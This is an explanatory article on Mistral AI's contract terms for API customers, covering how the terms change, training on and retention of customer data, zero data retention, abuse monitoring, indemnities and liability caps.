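# Mistral AI's Terms for API Customers: Data, Liability and Cloud Partners

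## Which contract does an API customer accept, and how can Mistral change it?

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, AI systems that read and write text. According to the *Timeline of Mistral AI*, former Google DeepMind and Meta AI researchers Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in April 2023 and raised €105 million in seed funding that June. Besides its chatbot, Le Chat, Mistral sells developers direct access to its models through a platform that it launched as La Plateforme in December 2023 and had renamed Mistral AI Studio by November 2025. Developers can use the platform to call the models from their own software, fine-tune them (train them further on their own examples) and build agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks.

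A developer who uses the platform enters a contract with Mistral, either by clicking a button or simply by starting to use the service. A few terms recur in that contract:

- An API (application programming interface) is an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives its answers.
- Input is what the customer sends to the model, including fine-tuning data, and Output is what the model returns.
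- In EU data protection law, the controller is the party that decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor is the party that handles the data on the controller's instructions.
- An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs when a third party brings a claim.
- A liability cap is the most that a party can have to pay under the contract.

### How the contract fits together

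Mistral has rearranged this contract twice since 2024. In 2024, API customers apparently accepted a document written only for the API. The evidence is indirect. Mistral AI's *Terms of service* for cloud customers, an undated text archived in October 2024, lists Mistral documents that do not apply to people who buy through a cloud provider, among them general Terms of Use, "API Terms of Service", separate terms for Le Chat and a data processing agreement.

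In February 2025 the API and the chatbot shared one contract. Mistral AI's *Conditions Générales de Service* (2025), the French text in force from 6 February 2025, opens with general terms for every service and adds special terms for particular products and customers. A developer on La Plateforme accepted the general terms, the special terms for La Plateforme and the Usage Policy, which lists forbidden uses. Paying developers also accepted the special terms for paid services. Anyone who processed personal data in the course of business also had to follow the data processing agreement. Where general and special terms conflicted, the special terms prevailed. The La Plateforme section was only a few pages long, but it was important because the general terms left the use of customers' data to the rules for each product.

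The February 2025 contract also made these documents the whole agreement unless the customer and Mistral had agreed otherwise in writing. Without such a written agreement, anything a Mistral employee had told the customer, such as a salesperson's reassurance about data handling, had no contractual force.

Hobbyists and companies accepted the same contract. Customers could use the API for personal needs, for internal business purposes or in their own products. Consumers in the EU had some extra rights, including 14 days to withdraw from a subscription.

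By 28 November 2025, a customer's contract with Mistral depended on how they used its products. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* (2025) cover personal use of Mistral AI Studio and Le Chat. A separate contract, the Commercial Terms of Service (the Commercial Terms), covers anyone who acts for a business or builds the models into products for other people. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026), effective 7 April 2026, make much the same distinction. The customer's size doesn't matter, so a student who releases an app to the public probably falls under the Commercial Terms.

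Consumer access to the API seems to have narrowed since then. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Terms of Service*, from 5 August 2026 consumers outside the European Economic Area can no longer use the API for personal needs, and Mistral AI Studio is for business customers only. ConductAtlas is an independent service that archives companies' terms and records changes to them. It reproduces some clauses word for word, but the August change comes from a summary that a language model wrote and no person read before publication, so it still needs checking against Mistral's own text.

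Mistral AI's *Welcome to our Legal Center*, the landing page for its current legal documents, groups them separately for consumers, commercial customers and business partners. In September 2026, the site's menu listed five documents for commercial customers, according to ConductAtlas's archived copy.

The Commercial Terms are the main contract, and the Additional Product Terms supplement them. An earlier version of the supplement, Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025), effective 28 November 2025, required customers using Mistral's servers to follow the Usage Policy and divided the duties under the EU's AI Act between Mistral and the customer. The Data Processing Addendum (DPA) governs personal data that Mistral handles for a business customer. Under Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), effective 12 March 2026, the customer is the controller and Mistral the processor, except when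 Mistral processes data for some of its own purposes, such as automated moderation. The DPA is part of the contract and prevails if it conflicts with the rest.

The remaining two documents are for customers who run the models somewhere other than on Mistral's servers. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), effective 28 May 2026, are a separate contract for people who buy through a cloud provider or a reseller. Mistral AI (2026) also published additional terms, effective 25 March 2026, for customers who install the models on their own machines under an order form (the signed purchase document). An ordinary API customer can skip both and read the Commercial Terms, the Additional Product Terms, the DPA and the Usage Policy.

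### Versions since the launch

The earliest capture of the Commercial Terms dates from 11 May 2026, more than five months after Mistral began sending business users to them. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* (2026), a change record of 29 May, reports three altered sentences but does not describe them. Another ConductAtlas record with the same title covers twelve altered sentences in the version of 5 August. ConductAtlas (2026) reported that a capture of 3 September contained no new substantive provisions. The version of 25 September was still in place when ConductAtlas last captured the terms, on 21 October.

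Mistral updates the other documents on separate schedules. In late October ConductAtlas listed a DPA dated 27 July 2026 and a Usage Policy dated 11 June 2026, both newer than the Commercial Terms of May. The Additional Product Terms also changed on 25 September, mostly in terminology and structure, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Additional Product Terms*. To know which contract applied on a given day, a customer needs the date of each document.

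| Date | Document | What the record holds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Terms at the launch of La Plateforme | Gap: text untraced | none |
| By October 2024 | API Terms of Service | Gap: only the title is known, from the cloud terms | Mistral AI |
| 6 February 2025 | General terms with special terms for La Plateforme | Full French text; one contract for chatbot and API | Mistral AI |
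| February to November 2025 | First Commercial Terms | Gap: text and starting date untraced | none |
| 28 November 2025 | Consumer terms outside the EU; Additional Terms | Business users go to the Commercial Terms; customers can object to harmful updates | Mistral AI, Mistral AI |
| 12 March 2026 | DPA | Full text | Mistral AI |
| 25 March 2026 | Terms for customers' own infrastructure | Full text, with its own right to object | Mistral AI |
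| 11 May 2026 (capture) | Commercial Terms | Earliest capture; effective date unknown | ConductAtlas |
| 28 May 2026 | Partner-served deployment terms | Separate contract for cloud and reseller customers | Mistral AI |
| 29 May 2026 (capture) | Commercial Terms | Three sentences changed; content unknown | ConductAtlas |
| 27 July 2026 | DPA | Newer version; gap: changes since March untraced | ConductAtlas |
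| 5 August 2026 | Commercial Terms | Reported changes to the definition of customer data, the training rules and the liability cap | ConductAtlas |
| 25 September 2026 | Commercial Terms | Reported loss of the right to object to updates | ConductAtlas |

### How Mistral can change the terms

Under the contract of 6 February 2025, Mistral could change the terms, the Usage Policy and the services themselves, including the models. It gave new features, legal requirements and security as examples of reasons for a change. If a change would have a significant negative effect on the customer, Mistral had to give at least 30 days' notice by email or inside the product. Any other change took effect on publication. The only remedy for a customer who disagreed was to stop using the services. Price increases also required 30 days' notice and began at the next renewal, so a subscriber could cancel first.

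The Additional Terms of 28 November 2025 let a business customer object to some updates and keep the old terms for a limited time. Mistral had to notify customers of material updates, which took effect 30 days later, while other updates applied as soon as Mistral posted them. A customer could object within 30 days to any update that had a "material adverse effect" on it. The old Additional Terms then applied until the end of the current order form or for 12 months after the objection, whichever came first.

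Suppose Mistral announced a harmful change on 1 March. Under the February 2025 contract, the customer would have until 31 March to accept it or leave. Under the November 2025 clause, the customer could object on 20 March and keep the old terms until 20 March of the following year, or until an order form expired.

A customer who objected could not use any feature or product that Mistral introduced after the change took effect, which seems to include new models. Still, a year is enough time to move a product to another supplier, which 30 days often is not. The customer could also object to "any update" with a material adverse effect, even one that Mistral had treated as a minor edit and put into force at once.

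That clause comes from the Additional Terms. According to ConductAtlas's summary, the Commercial Terms had a similar clause until September 2026, which let customers object to any material update and continue under the old terms for up to 12 months. This is looser than Mistral's November wording, which applied only if the update harmed the customer. The Commercial Terms may have been more generous, or the summary may leave out a condition.

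The version of 25 September 2026 reportedly removes this right. According to ConductAtlas, updates take effect immediately if they are not material or are made for legal compliance or security. For any other update, the customer's only remedy is to stop using the products before it takes effect. The archive preserves one sentence of the new clause word for word. That sentence makes "continued use of the Mistral AI Products on or after the effective date" an acceptance of the new terms.

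This matters more for an API customer than for someone who types into a chatbot. A company's software sends requests automatically, so a company that misses the notice accepts the new terms by keeping its product running. Quitting may also be expensive, because the same version makes all payments "non-refundable, non-cancellable, and non-creditable". On its face, that applies to a customer who has paid in advance and quits over a change in the terms.

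It is unclear whether customers have lost the right to object entirely. ConductAtlas' summary first calls the change a narrowing of that right, then treats it as an elimination. The archived sentence on continued use is consistent with elimination but does not rule out an exception elsewhere in the document. It is also unclear whether the Additional Product Terms, which Mistral revised on the same day, still have their own objection clause. If they do, an API customer could refuse a change to the product rules but not a change to the main contract.

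Customers who run the models on their own machines were in a better position, at least under the terms of 25 March 2026. Mistral gave them the same right to object within 30 days and keep the old additional terms for up to 12 months.

Mistral can change some of the contract without amending the main terms. Under the DPA of 12 March 2026, it may update its description of how it processes personal data when it adds products, features or subprocessors (outside companies that process data on its behalf). It may also revise its security measures, as long as overall security does not materially fall. Before engaging a new subprocessor, Mistral must give reasonable notice, and the customer then has ten days to object on data protection grounds. If the two sides cannot agree, the customer cannot block the subprocessor, and Mistral may end the contract or withdraw the affected products.

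### Governing law and courts

Under the contract of 6 February 2025, the customer's location determined which law applied and which courts heard disputes. For customers in the United States, California law applied, and the federal or state courts of Santa Clara County had exclusive jurisdiction. For all other customers, French law applied, and disputes went to the courts within the district of the Paris Court of Appeal.

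By May 2026 the regional split had changed. ConductAtlas' *Governing law for all other customers is France* (2026) reproduces a clause captured from the Commercial Terms on 11 May 2026. It applies French law and gives the Paris courts exclusive jurisdiction only if the customer is outside the "Americas Region or APAC [Asia-Pacific] Region". A company in Tokyo that came under French law in February 2025 would presumably now fall under the Asia-Pacific rule, and one in Toronto under the Americas rule. The clause does not specify which law and courts apply in those two regions, so a US customer cannot assume that the 2025 California arrangement still applies.

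French law can also apply to some of these customers through the DPA of 12 March 2026. If a customer is in a country outside the European Economic Area whose data protection the European Commission has not recognised as adequate, the DPA applies the EU's standard contractual clauses to transfers of personal data that Mistral makes as processor. French law governs those clauses and French courts hear disputes about them, whatever law governs the rest of the contract.

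## What does Mistral do with the data sent to its API?

Whether Mistral trains its models on an API customer's data depends mainly on whether the customer pays, which model it calls and which settings it has chosen. By default, Mistral also stores most prompts and answers for 30 days to check them for abuse. A customer can ask for zero data retention, under which Mistral keeps Input and Output only until it has generated the answer.

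### Training

Under the contract of 6 February 2025, Mistral AI could use a free customer's Input and Output to provide the service, run automated moderation, and improve or train its models. The customer granted an irrevocable, worldwide licence for these purposes. For training, the licence lasted as long as the intellectual property rights in the data. For copyrighted text, that is usually decades after the customer closes the account.

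Paying customers' data had much stronger protection. Mistral could use it only to provide and moderate the service, under a licence that ended with the subscription, and promised not to train on it. Mistral also promised all customers that it would not reuse the models they had fine-tuned.

The promise to paying customers was still there in Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), effective 28 November 2025, which excluded data from "the paid version of our APIs" from training. By May 2026 the Commercial Terms had a general promise not to train on customers' data, with five exceptions. ConductAtlas' *Training Data License and Opt-Out Carve-Outs* reproduces the clause as captured on 11 May. Mistral could train on:

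- data from free subscriptions and from two paid chatbot plans, unless the customer had opted out;
- data connected with feedback from the customer or its users;
- data that Mistral's automated moderation had flagged or a user had reported;
- data that an order form allowed it to use;
- data from experimental models, called Labs models.

The licence for all five was perpetual and irrevocable. A paying API customer could avoid most of these exceptions by being careful, but could not control what the moderation system flagged. If an automated filter wrongly flagged a confidential prompt, Mistral gained a permanent right to train on it.

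The DPA may have limited this right. Under the 12 March 2026 version, Mistral AI may not train on personal data if the customer has opted out, or if the product is opted out by default and the customer has not opted in. The DPA makes an exception for feedback but not for flagged content, and it prevails over the rest of the contract. So Mistral seemingly could not train on personal data in an opted-out customer's flagged prompt, though it could train on the rest of the prompt.

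The feedback rule applies even to customers who have opted out. When someone clicks "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" in one of Mistral's apps, Mistral may train on the rating and on the Input and Output that go with it. API calls won't normally trigger this rule, but an employee who tests a prompt in Mistral's chatbot and rates the answer will.

Mistral reportedly changed the system again in its Commercial Terms of 5 August 2026. According to ConductAtlas's machine-written summary, the new terms dropped the exception for free tiers and gave each product its own default, either opted in to training or opted out. They also added "access to data" and "coding environment" to the definition of customer data. The summary does not make clear whether the exception for flagged content remains.

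Mistral's help pages don't make clear whether a paying API customer's data is used for training by default. In July 2026, Mistral AI's *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used* said that customers on the paid Scale plan were opted out by default. By November, Mistral AI's *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?* instead described a pay-as-you-go plan whose customers could opt out at any time, which suggests that they were not already opted out.

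ConductAtlas reported in July 2026 that Mistral had removed the statement excluding paid API data from training from its privacy policy, although the new policy did not state that such training takes place. The July help page and the DPA still suggest that Mistral does not train on paid API data by default. But the removed statement was the clearest commitment, so paying customers have good reason to check their own settings.

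According to the July help page, the switch is in the Privacy menu of the Admin Console, under the heading "Anonymous improvement data", which is easy to miss because it doesn't mention training. Free users have to turn the switch off themselves. It is best to do this before sending anything sensitive, because opting out does not cancel a licence the customer has already granted. In its privacy policy of November 2025, Mistral also warned that it may face technical limits when people exercise their data rights over a trained model.

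### Labs and Preview models

Labs models, whose names begin with "labs", are experimental or pre-release models that Mistral offers to commercial customers for testing. ConductAtlas' *Labs Models Training Opt-Out Carve-Out* reproduces the clause that governed them in May 2026, which let Mistral train on their Input and Output "unless you have activated zero data retention". A customer's training opt-out for other products did not prevent this.

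The 5 August 2026 version reportedly extended the rule to a new category, Preview Models. It is unclear whether zero data retention still prevents training. ConductAtlas's record of the August change describes training as unavoidable for anyone who uses these models, but its overview of the September version says ConductAtlas understands zero data retention to prevent training on Labs data. A language model wrote both summaries, and neither quotes the current clause.

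According to *Zero data retention*, part of Mistral AI's technical documentation, as it stood in November 2026, the setting does not apply to Labs and Public Preview models. So even if the contract still has the exception, a customer apparently cannot use it. The only safe assumption is that Mistral may train on anything sent to these models. The May clause similarly advised customers not to use Labs models if they did not want their data used for training.

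This rule also affects major models. On 6 October 2026, Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* announced a public preview of the company's largest and most capable model, with access through the API. If a law firm with zero data retention had switched its software to the new model that day, perhaps just by changing the model's name in the code, zero data retention would no longer have protected its prompts. If the model also counted as a Preview Model under the Commercial Terms, Mistral could have trained on those prompts.

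### Storage

According to Open Terms Archive's *Mistral AI retains API prompts and outputs for 30 days* (2024), Mistral introduced the 30-day storage period when it changed its developer terms on 22 May 2024. The stated purpose was to "monitor abuse". The archive describes the change as the start of retention, but the entry does not quote the earlier terms, so it is unclear what Mistral stored before then.

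The privacy policy of 28 November 2025 kept this period. Mistral AI stored Input and Output while it generated the answer, and then for 30 "rolling" days. Each request has its own 30-day period, so Mistral always holds about a month of traffic from a company that uses the API every day.

Some services keep data for much longer:

- With the Agents API, Mistral keeps Input and Output until the customer closes its account.
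- With the fine-tuning API, it keeps the training examples until the customer deletes them or closes its account.
- The Files API stores the files that a customer uploads.
- If a customer turns on Studio Observability, a tool for inspecting how an application behaves, Mistral stores the records that the application sends to it.

Mistral may also keep data longer to meet legal obligations or deal with a dispute. It keeps technical logs, such as the type of network protocol used, for a year.

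A business customer can be less certain of the 30-day limit than these rules suggest. The privacy policy does not apply when a business uses the API to process personal data, and it gives its storage periods "for illustrative purposes". The DPA applies to such a business, but the March 2026 version gives the retention period only as "the duration of the Agreement". After the contract ends, Mistral deletes or returns the personal data, and the customer can no longer access it after 30 days. Mistral may well follow the 30-day rule for business customers too, but a company that needs a firm limit should try to get one written into its order form.

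Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced five-year retention for consumers who allow training on their data, but excluded API use from the change. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that Anthropic had begun to let enterprise customers keep Mythos and Fable prompts and responses on their own servers.

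Mistral hosts its data in France, according to *Mistral Vibe et vos données personnelles* (Belfiore, 2026). The data can still leave the EU. Mistral's privacy policy prioritizes EU suppliers but allows others in exceptional cases, and the DPA permits transfers abroad with legal safeguards. Mistral lists its subprocessors on its Trust Center page, where customers can sign up for email notices of changes. If a subprocessor fails to meet its data protection duties under the DPA, Mistral remains liable to the customer.

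A customer can ask Mistral for documents showing that it complies with the DPA. If the documents aren't enough, the customer may arrange one on-site audit a year, at its own expense and with at least 90 days' notice. The two sides choose the auditor together. A small developer probably can't afford an audit to check that Mistral deletes data on time.

### Abuse monitoring

Mistral uses the stored data to look for breaches of its terms and Usage Policy. Under the Additional Terms of 28 November 2025, it may monitor use of its products "through automated means" to enforce its rules and keep the products secure.

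Under the DPA of 12 March 2026, Mistral AI is normally a processor but becomes a controller when it runs automated moderation. This fits the definitions in EU law, because Mistral monitors customers for its own reasons. It decides what counts as abuse and uses the results to enforce its own contract, including against the customer.

As a controller, Mistral needs its own legal basis for handling the data. Its November 2025 privacy policy lists performance of its contract with the user as the basis for moderation. This is straightforward for someone who has signed up with Mistral, but harder to apply to, for example, a bank's client who types personal details into the bank's chatbot, since the client has no contract with Mistral. The DPA does not name a legal basis for this case.

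Mistral is also a controller when it turns usage data, such as billing and performance figures, into statistics for its own business. Under the DPA, it may not use Input or Output to produce these statistics, or use the statistics to train models.

The DPA, the Additional Terms and the privacy policy describe the monitoring as automated, but they don't state whether an employee reads a prompt after the system flags it. The privacy policy allows authorised staff to see personal data when their jobs require it, and it states that Mistral does not use automated decision-making when it processes personal data. If this covers moderation, a person presumably decides what to do about a flag and would probably need to read the prompt. A customer with confidential data should therefore assume that human review is possible.

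None of the three documents gives a separate storage period for flagged content, so it is unclear whether Mistral deletes it after 30 days like everything else. None of them commits Mistral to telling the customer about a flag.

A similar problem arises when customers report prohibited content, which the Additional Terms require them to do promptly when they find it. Reporting it gives Mistral a perpetual right to use the associated content to improve its products. For example, a company that reports a threat in a long conversation about a client may give Mistral permanent rights over other parts of that conversation.

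### Zero data retention

In February 2025, zero data retention was available only to paying customers. They had to explain in detail their legitimate reason for wanting it, and Mistral AI could refuse at its sole discretion. The contract did not define "legitimate reason".

The procedure in November 2026 was much the same:

1. A customer on the pay-as-you-go plan applies through the Help Center or contacts support, and explains its reason.
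2. Mistral reviews the request and approves or denies it. Mistral AI's *Can I activate Zero Data Retention (ZDR)?* confirms that the decision is at the company's discretion.
3. If Mistral approves the request, the setting appears in the customer's Admin Panel, under the privacy settings for Vibe (the new name of Le Chat). If it refuses, it sends an email.
4. From then on, Mistral does not store or log Input and Output from supported requests for longer than it needs to generate the answer. The 2025 contract made an exception for storage that the law requires.

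The customer should wait for the setting to appear before it sends anything sensitive, since Mistral has not yet processed the request until then.

The setting works only for requests that Mistral can answer without storing anything. According to Mistral AI's documentation, these include ordinary text generation, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), moderation, classification and speech. The setting does not cover agents, stored conversations, document libraries, uploaded files or files for batch processing. Mistral can therefore still store a lot of a customer's data with the setting on, depending on which features the customer's product uses.

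Mistral's OCR service, which extracts text from scanned documents, has zero data retention by default, but two related features, Annotation and Document QnA, do not. If a company scans contracts and then uses Document QnA to ask questions about them, only the scanning step has zero data retention by default.

Mistral treats zero data retention and the training opt-out as separate controls, so customers can opt out of training without having zero data retention. Customers who do have it still have reason to check their training setting, because they may use an agent or another feature that zero data retention does not cover.

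Activating zero data retention also ends abuse monitoring on the API. Under the March 2026 DPA, Mistral's authority to handle personal data for this purpose does not apply while the setting is active. The exception covers only this monitoring, so Mistral might still run other automated checks, such as a filter that acts while the model generates an answer.

This improves confidentiality for a law firm or a hospital, because Mistral holds no month-long store of prompts that an employee could read, a hacker could steal or a court could order it to hand over. But some misuse is visible only across many requests. Someone planning a cyberattack could split the work into dozens of harmless-looking questions, and Mistral has little chance of noticing the pattern without stored prompts. This is probably why it asks for a reason before it turns monitoring off.

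Zero data retention also makes Mistral less likely to notice if someone steals the customer's API key or if one of the customer's own users abuses its product. The customer can partly make up for this by keeping its own logs, but it would then have sensitive data to protect. It can also check prompts with Mistral's moderation endpoint, which is covered by zero data retention too.

### The same prompt sent four ways

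Suppose a developer sends the same prompt to a standard model on 1 March in four ways. The developer has not changed the training setting or given feedback, and nobody has flagged or reported the prompt. The table is based on the privacy policy of November 2025 and the DPA of March 2026.

| How the developer sends the prompt | How long Mistral stores it | Can Mistral train on it? | Does Mistral monitor it for abuse? |
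|---|---|---|---|
| Free API access | Until about 31 March | Yes | Yes |
| Paid API access | Until about 31 March | No | Yes |
| Paid API access with zero data retention | Until it has generated the answer | No | No API abuse monitoring |
| Paid access through the Agents API | Until the developer closes the account | No | Yes |

A copy of the free user's prompt could remain in a training set after 31 March, the date in the first row, because the privacy policy gives no storage period for data that Mistral has selected for training. If the developer opted out on 10 March, Mistral would then stop using the data for training, but it might already have trained a model on the prompt.

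The answers for paid access are less certain under the later terms because Mistral removed its explicit promise about paid API data from the privacy policy in July 2026. The Agents API row is the easiest to overlook. If a developer turns a simple chatbot into an agent, users may notice little difference, but Mistral will now keep their conversations for as long as the account exists, even if the developer has zero data retention for everything else.

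## Who is responsible for what a customer builds?

A company that builds a product on Mistral's API is responsible for almost everything the product does. Mistral promises to cover some intellectual property claims, but the exclusions are so broad that the promise may give little protection to a company with an ordinary application.

### The customer's duties

Under the contract of 6 February 2025, the customer owned its Input and Output as far as the law allowed, and Mistral AI transferred any rights it had in the Output. Mistral AI's help page *Who owns input and output in Vibe and Mistral's APIs* gives API users the same answer. Under the contract, however, another customer might receive an identical answer, which the first customer would not own.

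The same contract gave the customer several duties:

- It had to have all the rights and permissions it needed to send the Input.
- It had to check that the Output was accurate and suitable for its purpose.
- It could not pass the Output off as the work of a human.
- If it turned off Mistral's output filters, which only some services had, it was solely responsible for the Output that the models generated.

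Another safeguard, the API's "safe mode", is off unless the customer turns it on. According to the *Mistral Transparency Report* by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, safe mode adds instructions to the prompt to prevent risky answers. Leaving it off probably doesn't count as disabling a filter, since it changes the prompt and doesn't screen the Output.

Mistral's Commercial Terms also told customers to "always verify" Output before relying on it or making it available to third parties, according to the 11 May 2026 text reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Output Accuracy Disclaimer*. An employee can check a weekly report this way, but not every answer from a chatbot that serves thousands of people a day. The chatbot's developer can test sample questions and add automatic checks, but users will still receive answers that no one has reviewed.

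Customers should check ConductAtlas's quotations of the May clauses in the Commercial Terms against Mistral's own text. ConductAtlas's *Clause CA-P-010622* from October 2026 lists correction notices for two quotations that left out short qualifying passages and three provisions that had no source in any capture.

The customer is also responsible for what other people do with its account. ConductAtlas found that the version of 25 September 2026 makes the customer "solely responsible" for activities under its account and in connection with its offerings (the products it builds for its own users). The February 2025 contract applied a similar rule even to activity the customer had not started, such as requests made with a stolen API key.

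Agents add to this risk because they can act on other systems. According to ConductAtlas, the Additional Product Terms of 25 September 2026 let Mistral's products connect to outside services using a customer's stored passwords and keys. The terms make the customer solely responsible for actions taken with these credentials at the customer's request. If a customer asks an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes the wrong files, the customer probably bears the loss.

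Under the February 2025 contract, the customer was solely responsible for the fine-tuning process, and Mistral accepted no responsibility for how well the resulting model worked. The fine-tuned model did not count as Output, so the ownership clause did not cover it. Customers who deleted their accounts lost access to their fine-tuned models.

Testing a product for weaknesses can break the contract. In February 2025 Mistral banned vulnerability tests on its services and attempts to get around their moderation. Stanford CRFM cites a similar ban and concludes that Mistral offers no safe harbour (a promise not to sue) to outside researchers who test its models in good faith. A developer can test its own code, but tricking its chatbot into giving dangerous answers arguably tests Mistral's model too, so the developer should get written permission first.

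### Limits on Output

Under the February 2025 contract, customers could not use Output to reverse-engineer Mistral's services, even after modifying it.

By May 2026, the Commercial Terms also barred customers from using image Outputs to develop or train a competing image generator, to the extent that the law allows such a ban. ConductAtlas' *Output Restrictions* reproduces the clause, which does not mention text.

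Mistral's web search can also return links, images and snippets from other sites. Under the Additional Terms of 28 November 2025, Mistral AI did not treat this material as the customer's content. The customer could view it but not store it, resell it or use it for machine learning. A price-comparison app, for example, could save the model's answer but not the snippets shown with it.

Under the Additional Product Terms of 25 September 2026, customers must disclose that audio content is wholly or partly AI-generated if the law requires it.

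### The Usage Policy and suspension

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) applies to every person and organisation that uses the products on Mistral's own platform. The version that took effect on 28 November 2025, which Mistral has since updated, bans obvious abuses such as fraud, threats and child sexual abuse material. Some of its rules could also affect ordinary businesses. For example, it bans content related to operating energy, transport and water infrastructure where the activity has a high risk of physical harm.

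The policy also bans professional advice "without proper qualification", and its examples include "any form of health-related guidance". An app that suggests exercises for back pain could break this rule. The policy doesn't make clear whether the app's developer or its user needs the qualification.

A customer can also face consequences for what its users do. If one person uses a customer's writing app to produce phishing emails and Mistral's automated monitoring flags them, Mistral may act against the customer's account, which all the app's other users depend on. The customer therefore needs rules for its users and a way to block those who break them.

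Under the February 2025 contract, Mistral could suspend or close an account if:

- the customer broke the terms or the Usage Policy;
- the customer did not pay on time;
- the law required it;
- continued use could cause risk or harm to Mistral, its users or anyone else.

The clause did not require Mistral to warn the customer first. A customer who thought Mistral had made a mistake could email support, but Mistral set no deadline for a reply. Under the November 2025 Usage Policy, Mistral may also report violations to the authorities, and it promises to report all actual or suspected child sexual abuse material.

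Mistral doesn't need a reason to withdraw beta products. ConductAtlas' *Beta Products Disclaimer and Termination* reproduces a clause from the May 2026 Commercial Terms that let Mistral do so at any time without liability.

### Warranties and indemnities

In February 2025 Mistral warranted only that its services would substantially match their documentation if the customer used them as the contract required. It did not promise uninterrupted service or accurate Output. The version of 25 September 2026 provides the products "as is", according to ConductAtlas. But the May clause on beta products mentioned warranties for Mistral's products "more broadly", so a limited warranty may still exist elsewhere in the terms, though a wrong answer from a model is unlikely to breach it.

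The February 2025 contract also had an indemnity in each direction for claims by third parties:

| | The customer's indemnity | Mistral's indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Use of the services in breach of the contract; the customer's offering; its Input and Output | Claims that Mistral's services infringe intellectual property rights |
| Costs | Damages and other costs, including reasonable lawyers' fees | Court awards and settlements |
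| Listed exclusions | None | Eight |

The customer's side was much broader. It had to cover any third-party claim related to its offering, even if it had followed every rule. Mistral's indemnity did not apply if the claim resulted directly or indirectly from:

- combining the services with products that Mistral did not supply, including the customer's offering;
- fine-tuning or other changes by anyone except Mistral;
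- the Input, including fine-tuning data;
- the customer's changes to the Output;
- a breach of the contract or the law;
- a use that the customer knew, or should have known, was likely to break the law or infringe someone's rights;
- the customer's offering, if the claim would not have arisen without it;
- beta services.

A travel company might build a chatbot that combines a Mistral model with the company's own notes and shortens the answers to fit a phone screen. If a publisher sues the company because one answer copies a page of its guidebook, Mistral could argue that the notes caused the copying, that the company altered the Output, or that the publisher would have had no claim without the chatbot, and it needs only one of these arguments to succeed.

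The company would have a better case if the claim had nothing to do with its chatbot. For example, a patent holder might argue that the model itself uses the patented invention, so every API customer would face the same claim. Protection against such claims doesn't cover the more likely problem of an application showing a user something it shouldn't.

It is unclear who covers a claim over unaltered Output. The February 2025 contract defined the customer's data as both Input and Output, so the customer had to indemnify Mistral for claims over Output. But Mistral's own indemnity excluded *altered* Output, which suggests that it covered unaltered Output. Both indemnities could arguably apply to the same claim.

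Either side could also lose its protection if it did not promptly notify the other of a claim, let the other control the defence and cooperate with it. A customer who settled with the publisher and then asked Mistral for reimbursement would probably get nothing.

According to ConductAtlas, the version of 25 September 2026 still contains both indemnities. The archived text of the customer's indemnity starts with use that violates the terms and then cuts off, so it is unclear whether the customer must still cover every claim over its offering. ConductAtlas does not reproduce Mistral's exclusions.

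Since 5 August 2026, Mistral has reportedly given no intellectual property indemnity for other developers' models that customers use through its platform. Customers who use those models would need to get an indemnity from the model's developer.

### The liability cap

Under the February 2025 contract, Mistral's total liability could not exceed €100 or what the customer had paid for the service concerned in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. The contract set no cap on the customer's liability, and it protected only Mistral from claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits. These limits applied only as far as the law allowed.

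The version of 25 September 2026 is more balanced. The cap applies to each party and equals what the customer paid Mistral in the 12 months before the events that led to the claim. The sentence that ConductAtlas quotes has no €100 minimum, so a customer who has paid nothing might recover nothing. The exclusion of indirect losses now also applies to both parties. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* quotes the September wording, which lists lost profits, revenue and data.

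The February 2025 liability cap had no exception for Mistral's indemnity, so Mistral could apparently limit even a payment it had promised for an infringement claim to 12 months' fees. Earlier in 2026, the cap did not apply to claims for breach of confidentiality, but according to ConductAtlas, the version of 5 August removed that exception. The cap would presumably now apply if Mistral leaked a customer's confidential prompts.

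It is unclear whether the current cap applies to the indemnities. ConductAtlas's summary mentions only the confidentiality exception, and the sentence it quotes from the September version has no exceptions, but other parts of the terms might contain some. Customers should check this before they sign, because the answer can greatly affect the outcome of a large claim.

### A €200,000 loss

A company has paid Mistral €500 a month for a year, so the cap is €6,000 under both versions. Its application then sends wrong orders to suppliers. The company loses €150,000 in profits and spends €50,000 correcting the orders.

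The company could not recover its lost profits, because the terms exclude indirect losses. To recover the other €50,000, it would have to show that Mistral broke the contract, which is difficult because Mistral never promised accurate Output. Even if it succeeded, it would receive at most €6,000, or 3% of its total loss.

The result is different if one of the company's clients relies on a wrong answer and loses €200,000. The client has no contract with Mistral, so the cap does not limit its claim, and it could try to sue either company. The table shows the outcome if the claim succeeds in full, excluding legal costs. Its last row covers a separate infringement claim that falls under Mistral's indemnity.

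| Claim for €200,000 | Contract of February 2025 | Commercial Terms of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The client sues the company | The company pays; Mistral's indemnity doesn't apply | The same |
| The client sues Mistral | The company reimburses Mistral in full | If the company's indemnity applies, it pays €6,000 if the cap covers indemnities and €200,000 if not |
| A rights holder sues the company for infringement | Mistral apparently pays no more than €6,000 | Mistral pays €6,000 if the cap covers indemnities and €200,000 if not |

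A cap on indemnities would therefore help the company when a client sues Mistral, but hurt it when a rights holder sues the company. The company can reduce its risk by buying insurance and, where the law allows, capping its liability in its contracts with clients.

### Duties under AI laws

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. Broadly, a provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses an AI system in its work. A company that sells a recruitment tool built on a Mistral model is normally the provider of that tool, and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer.

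Mistral's contract follows this division. Under the Additional Terms of 28 November 2025, Mistral is the provider of its own products that the law covers, but never of a customer's product. The customer must meet its own obligations when it provides, deploys or distributes what it has built.

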